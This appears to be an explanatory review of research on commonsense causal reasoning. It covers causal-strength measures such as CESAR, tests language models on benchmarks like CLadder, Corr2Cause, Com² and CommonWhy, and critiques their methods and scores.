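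A statement can be "valid" here without being true. In another example from the instructions, someone starts smoking and decades later suffers from heart disease and stroke, and the defeater is "Nicotine has been shown to soothe the heart." This is medically wrong, but anyone who believed it would have less reason to blame the smoking. δ-CAUSAL therefore tests how a score responds to an argument, regardless of whether the argument is sound.

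Cui, Milikic and colleagues counted a supporter as correct if it raised a measure's score and a defeater as correct if it lowered it.

| Measure | Correct on supporters | Correct on defeaters | Defeaters that wrongly raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEQ | 83.1% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| ROCK | 32.5% | 68.6% | 31.4% |
| CESAR | 84.6% | 75.8% | 24.2% |

CEQ and ROCK barely distinguish supporters, which argue for a causal link, from defeaters, which argue against it. CEQ's score rose for 83.1 percent of supporters, but also for 82.5 percent of defeaters. It rises for most added text, as one would expect from its formula if the new words are simply added to the cause. ROCK's score rose for only 32.5 percent of supporters and 31.4 percent of defeaters. The gap between supporters and defeaters is therefore 0.6 points for CEQ and 1.1 for ROCK, compared with 60.4 for CESAR.

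The paper highlights a 69.7 percent relative improvement in the geometric mean of the two accuracies, from 47.2 for ROCK to 80.1 for CESAR. The geometric mean falls further below the ordinary average the more the two accuracies differ. The ordinary average is about 50 percent for both CEQ and ROCK, the level expected from random guessing, and about 80 percent for CESAR.

CESAR had an advantage, though, because its training closely resembled the test. Cui, Milikic and colleagues trained it on 68,220 examples derived from e-CARE and its explanations. They set the target score at 0.7 for a causal pair, 1.0 for a pair with its explanation and 0.0 for an unrelated pair. They also asked ChatGPT to write the opposite of each explanation, to imitate defeaters, and set the target for those at 0.2. CESAR was thus trained to raise the score for some additions and lower it for others, while CEQ and ROCK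 were not.

The test was still meaningful because people wrote δ-CAUSAL's defeaters, which do not simply negate an explanation. ChatGPT also made mistakes when writing opposites. It turned "Attempts yield results" into "Not attempting ensures no results", which doesn't contradict the original, and the researchers think such errors limited CESAR's accuracy on defeaters. On COPA, where the task is to give the right alternative the higher score, CESAR reached 70.7 percent, ROCK 63.2 and CEQ 57.8. CESAR's lead was much smaller on COPA, which is less like the task it was trained on.

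The targets also affect what a CESAR score means. The 0.72 for the burning house is close to the 0.7 that the researchers chose for ordinary causal pairs, and it does not mean that 72 percent of fires burn a house down. δ-CAUSAL also can't be used to check whether the size of a score is right, because its labels record only the direction of each change, which Cui, Milikic and colleagues list as a limitation.

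They also asked GPT-3.5 to write supporters and defeaters. The three graduate students judged 88.2 percent of its supporters and 83.8 percent of its defeaters valid, which was 4.5 and 10.7 points lower than for those written by people. Sometimes the model denied the effect instead of adding a reason to doubt the link. The human examples came from the finished dataset, after other workers had removed bad ones, so the comparison probably favored the human writers. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and its result is now only of historical interest.

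### Proposals for future work

The survey's proposals begin with context. Exercise is usually healthy but can be dangerous for someone with a heart condition, so Cui and colleagues want measures that take such differences into account. They credit the philosopher John Dupré with "contextual-unanimity causality" and give this condition for C to cause E, where B ranges over all possible contexts:

Σ P(E|C, B) × P(B) > Σ P(E|¬C, B) × P(B).

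Dupré argued in 1984 against contextual unanimity, the thesis that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every relevant set of background conditions. *Probabilistic Causality*, Dupré's later reply to Eells, states the thesis and mentions the 1984 criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* gives the counterexample. Suppose a very rare gene makes smoking lower its carriers' risk of lung cancer. Contextual unanimity would then imply that smoking does not cause lung cancer, but few people would give up the claim that it does because of such a gene.

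Hitchcock (2010), in *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation*, explains that Dupré preferred to average over background factors. The survey's formula also averages over them, so it is close to Dupré's view, though the survey gives it the name of the view he rejected. The formula is useful because averaging removes the confounding that distorted the measures of Suppes, Eells and Good, provided that the contexts include the confounder and are not themselves effects of C. For example, with hot and cool days as the contexts, both sides equal 0.35 for ice cream and drownings, so the condition correctly fails.

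Since nobody can list every context, Cui and colleagues next propose choosing a small set of relevant ones, B′, that maximises

Σ P(E|C, B) × P(B) − λ × (number of contexts in B′),

where the sum covers the chosen contexts and λ is a penalty for each one. Here ¬C has disappeared. The objective never compares the cause with its absence, so it favours contexts in which the effect is common for any reason. With λ = 0.1, hot days at the resort score 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.20, cool days score −0.05, and both together score 0.15. The procedure would pick hot days as the context that best explains how ice cream causes drowning.

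Restoring the comparison with ¬C would solve only part of the problem. Maximising the benefit of exercise would still leave out heart patients, for whom the benefit is small or negative, even though they were the reason for studying context. A better objective would reward large differences in either direction.

The proposal on complex structures contains the faulty equation that turns a confounder into a collider. Correct equations would make ice cream sales and drownings each depend on the weather, but someone would still have to think of measuring the temperature before the confounder could be found. The accompanying call for benchmarks with confounders, colliders and causal chains is sounder, because most existing datasets consist of single pairs.

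Cui and colleagues also suggest studying when to intervene and how effects change over time, building probabilistic models such as Bayesian networks, and linking causes and effects across text, images, audio and video.

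## How well do language models reason about everyday causes?

Cui and colleagues answer this question favourably but briefly. Their history of causal reasoning methods ends with prompted LLMs, which they credit with "more accurate understanding, predictions, and explanations" of causal scenarios. They don't say how much more accurate these models are, or on which benchmark. They give one line to an experimental study of the question by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), in a list of related surveys in an appendix.

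The survey describes LLMs as a source of reliable cause-effect pairs but also notes that they can hallucinate. Both can be right, because choosing a cause from given options is easier than writing one. In Roemmele and Gordon's test, for example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was much better at answering COPA questions than at writing valid new ones.

### Wet ground and the minimum wage

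Jin's *Multi-Agent LLMs to Assist Causal Reasoning in Science*, an undated set of slides that cites work from 2025, distinguishes between questions a model can answer from common sense, such as "Why is ground wet?" (it rained, or someone used a sprinkler), and questions that require data, such as whether a higher minimum wage affects employment. Jin's slide about the survey lists the limitation "Cannot handle precise causal relations, or causality under question", which probably refers to commonsense causality in general. Common sense can't tell us how many jobs a wage rise creates or destroys, or settle a question on which economists disagree.

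In one of Jin's examples of the second kind, the number is right but the conclusion is wrong. The Causal AI Scientist, a tool from Jin's group, uses an LLM and a decision tree to choose a statistical method. The researchers gave it data from a well-known study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The tool chose difference in differences, which subtracts the change in Pennsylvania from the change in New Jersey over the same period.

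It estimated an effect of 2.75 full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant, almost exactly the published 2.76. A positive number means that employment in New Jersey rose relative to Pennsylvania, but the slide's interpretation is that the wage increase "decreased employment". The standard error of 1.69 is also large enough that the true effect could be zero.

In early 2026 Jin still treated LLMs' ability to reason about causes as an open question. Western University's announcement of Jin's February talk, *Can LLMs Achieve Causal Reasoning and Cooperation?* (2026), lists among the aims assessing what modern LLMs can and can't do, and improving them by guiding them step by step through formal methods.

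### Formal questions

Jin's slides also give early scores on two formal benchmarks. On Corr2Cause, where a model decides whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29 in 2023, compared with 20 for random guessing. (F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true claims it finds, and the maximum is 100.)

CLadder, also from 2023, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions that give a causal structure and some probabilities. In one, physically vulnerable people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to die, and the model has to answer whether vaccination improves survival.

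Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population is vulnerable, and that 80 percent of vulnerable people but only 20 percent of healthy people get vaccinated. Vaccination cuts the death rate from 20 to 10 percent for vulnerable people and from 2 to 1 percent for healthy people. Then 8.2 percent of vaccinated people die (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1), compared with 5.6 percent of unvaccinated people (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2). Vaccination looks harmful, although it halves the death rate in both groups.

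GPT-4 answered 62 percent of the CLadder questions correctly, while guessing would get 50 percent. Its score rose to 70 percent with a prompt called causal chain-of-thought. This prompt has the model write out the causal graph, state the question formally, collect the relevant probabilities and derive a formula before doing the arithmetic.

Those scores are now out of date. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), a study of CLadder, reports a score of about 93 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting. The study also finds that CLadder's code makes the answers predictable at three levels. Models could use the predictability at each level as a shortcut, so some of their correct answers may not come from causal reasoning.

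*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), a newer study of Corr2Cause, found that conventional models do well on the benchmark after extensive training on it but fail when only the variable names change. It also found that models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, have an advantage. The study predates the 2026 frontier models, and GPT-4's score of 29 doesn't indicate how they would do.

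*CauSciBench*, which Jin co-wrote, is closer to the minimum wage question. The model has to choose a method and variables, calculate an effect and interpret the result. The 2025 version in Jin's slides has 367 questions drawn from published research, textbooks and synthetic data. The best of 28 combinations of model and prompting method chose the right statistical method for 77 percent of the real research questions and 93 percent of the synthetic ones. The lowest average error in the size of the effect was 49 percent on real data and 8 percent on synthetic data. Jin does not name the models behind these figures. In *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, Sawarni (2026) also says the main difficulty is in the details of research design, not in the computation.

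Marking can make models look worse than they are, because a correct formula can be written differently from the expected one. At the resort, where ice cream has no effect on drownings, P(drowning | do(ice cream)) equals P(drowning), but a program that compares the two as text would treat them as different. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), with Jin as last author, presents a checker that searches for a chain of valid steps from the model's formula to the expected one.

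On CLadder, exact matching accepted 58 percent of the formulas from Mistral-7B, while the checker accepted 94 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the acceptance rate rose only from 88 to 90 percent. All four models tested were small. The finding doesn't change GPT-4's score of 62 percent, because that score counts yes-or-no answers.

A similar problem arises from asking a model the same question many times and keeping the most common answer. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60 percent of the answers are valid but split evenly among four formulas, while the other 40 percent all give the same wrong one. The wrong answer wins because each valid formula gets only 15 percent. In tests on open models with at most 32 billion parameters, checking each answer against the causal graph raised accuracy on such questions from about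 30 to 42 percent.

### Ranking supporters and defeaters

People rarely have a graph and a list of probabilities when they reason about everyday causes. In *Nuance Matters*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2024) came closer to common sense by testing whether a model is consistent about how much an added fact strengthens or weakens a causal link.

Cui et al. gave 21 models cause-effect pairs from δ-CAUSAL, each with one supporter and one defeater. For each pair, the model wrote two weaker and two stronger versions of both the supporter and the defeater, making five of each. It then had to rank all ten from the strongest defeater to the strongest supporter.

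GPT-4o ranked the supporter above the defeater in 96.4 percent of the possible pairings, where a random order would give about 50 percent. Models did much worse at ordering the defeaters relative to one another. Cui, Li and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the intended order minus the share in the reverse order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.440, which means it put about 72 percent of the pairs in the intended order. GPT-4o scored 0.229, or about 61 percent.

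The test measures only self-consistency, so a model that writes a bad argument as its strongest and then ranks it as the strongest loses no marks. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because the "stronger" defeater a model writes may be no stronger than the original. In the example of the littered scenic spot, it isn't obvious whether daily volunteers or fines for littering would do more to keep tourists coming.

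In their 2025 survey, Cui, Mouchel and Faltings cite this study for the claim that models with up to 7 billion parameters barely beat a random baseline. That is true of Llama 2 7B, but Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, ranked the supporter above the defeater in 74 percent of pairings. All 21 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current models would do.

### Recall or reasoning?

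In their 2025 survey, Cui, Mouchel and Faltings credit LLMs with strong causal abilities, but they attribute the models' invented causes and self-contradictions mostly to memorised patterns. For this explanation they rely on Matej Zečević and colleagues (2023), who called LLMs "causal parrots". On this view, a model links smoking to cancer because the link is stated many times in its training text, not because the model can infer causes.

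In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to test the idea with news articles published after the training data of the four models they tested ended. The articles appeared in the BBC and the *Guardian* between January and April 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned them into a set of multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, called CausalProbe 2024. The hard version includes false cause-effect pairs as wrong options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

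| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (2011) | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE (2022) | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| CausalProbe, easy (2024) | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe, hard (2024) | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mainly retrieve causal knowledge from their training and cannot work out new causal relations. But the table also shows large drops that can't be explained by how new the material is. Claude 3 Opus did 13 points worse on e-CARE than on COPA, although the material for both was public before its training ended. It also did almost 7 points worse on the hard questions about news than on the easy ones, which come from the same articles. Harder questions, or mistakes GPT-3.5 Turbo made in writing them, probably also explain some of the remaining drop.

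The survey also argues from the way LLMs work. An LLM predicts each word from the words before it, and the order of words in a sentence need not match the order of cause and effect. For example, "The school closed because it rained" puts the effect first. This is a weak argument, because people also speak one word at a time, and the order in which a model produces words doesn't determine what it computes before choosing them.

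Kıcıman and colleagues reached a more favourable view in 2023. Their methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 97 percent on a test of which of two named variables causes the other, and 92 percent on a counterfactual test. Both tests were public, so the models may have recalled some answers from their training data. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) argues that LLMs have memorised other popular causal datasets, and proposes building new tests from scientific papers published after a model's training.

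Hanna Dettki and colleagues (2025) compared four LLMs with people on problems in which two causes share an effect. GPT-3.5 often gave nonsensical answers, but GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini Pro were often closer to the correct probabilities than people were. Even these models did not fully reproduce a pattern called explaining away. For example, learning that a patient with high blood pressure eats a very salty diet makes a genetic cause less likely. This inference requires combining facts about salt and genes, not just recalling them.

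Jin's slides contain more evidence against the idea that models rely on recall alone. Jin's group wrote questions from scientific papers that appeared before and after the models' training data ended, and the models were not notably less accurate on the later ones. The questions were not specifically about everyday causes, so this result doesn't directly refute Chi and colleagues.

Recall and reasoning are also hard to separate in this field, since even the question about the broken toe requires some of both. Relying on memory is a weakness mainly when the situation is unusual and the familiar answer is wrong.

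### Newer tests of everyday causes

Simple questions no longer distinguish between strong models. In *CommonWhy*, Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026) describe LLM performance as "near-ideal" on existing benchmarks about general concepts, including COPA, though they give no COPA score of their own. Claude 3 Opus's 99.1 percent on COPA already left almost no room for improvement, even allowing for the word cues in the answers. That model dates from 2024, and current models may well do better than its 86.1 percent on e-CARE.

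In *Com²*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs on longer chains of events. GPT-4o chose the right long-term outcome in 81 percent of straightforward cases. When a sudden event interrupted the usual chain, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 32 percent, and o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 30 percent. Xiong and colleagues conclude that LLMs struggle with uncommon situations, such as someone with a calcium deficiency playing basketball.

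Flaws in the questions may partly explain the low scores. All 16 models scored between 24 and 34 percent on the interrupted chains, and the highest score came from Qwen2 7B, a small open model. A sound test would probably separate such different models more clearly. People averaged 92 percent across the main set, but they had the causal graphs that the researchers had used to build the questions. Their score therefore helps check whether the answers follow from the graphs, but it is not a fair comparison with models that received only the questions.

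CommonWhy has 15,000 "why" questions about particular people, places and events. One asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. Acceptable answers include that An was born in 2003, long after Choi took office in 1979, and that Choi did not come to power through a public election. The model has to write its own explanation, so it can't succeed by eliminating a bad option. Toroghi and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers:

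| Model | Well-known subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 68.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6 | 40.9 |

The gap between well-known and obscure subjects is at most about 4 points, and both sets use the same underlying rules. The models' lack of knowledge about obscure people therefore explains little of the overall error rate.

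The marking may also have lowered the scores. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was logically equivalent to one on a list, so a model would get no credit for a valid reason missing from the list. Two annotators extended the lists, but they added only causes that both had found. Many of the questions also concern rules about visas, votes and citizenship more than ordinary causes such as rain or a dropped hammer. OpenAI has released newer models since o3 and GPT-5.1, including the GPT-5.6 Sol that scored about 93 percent in the CLadder study, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score above 68.5 percent.
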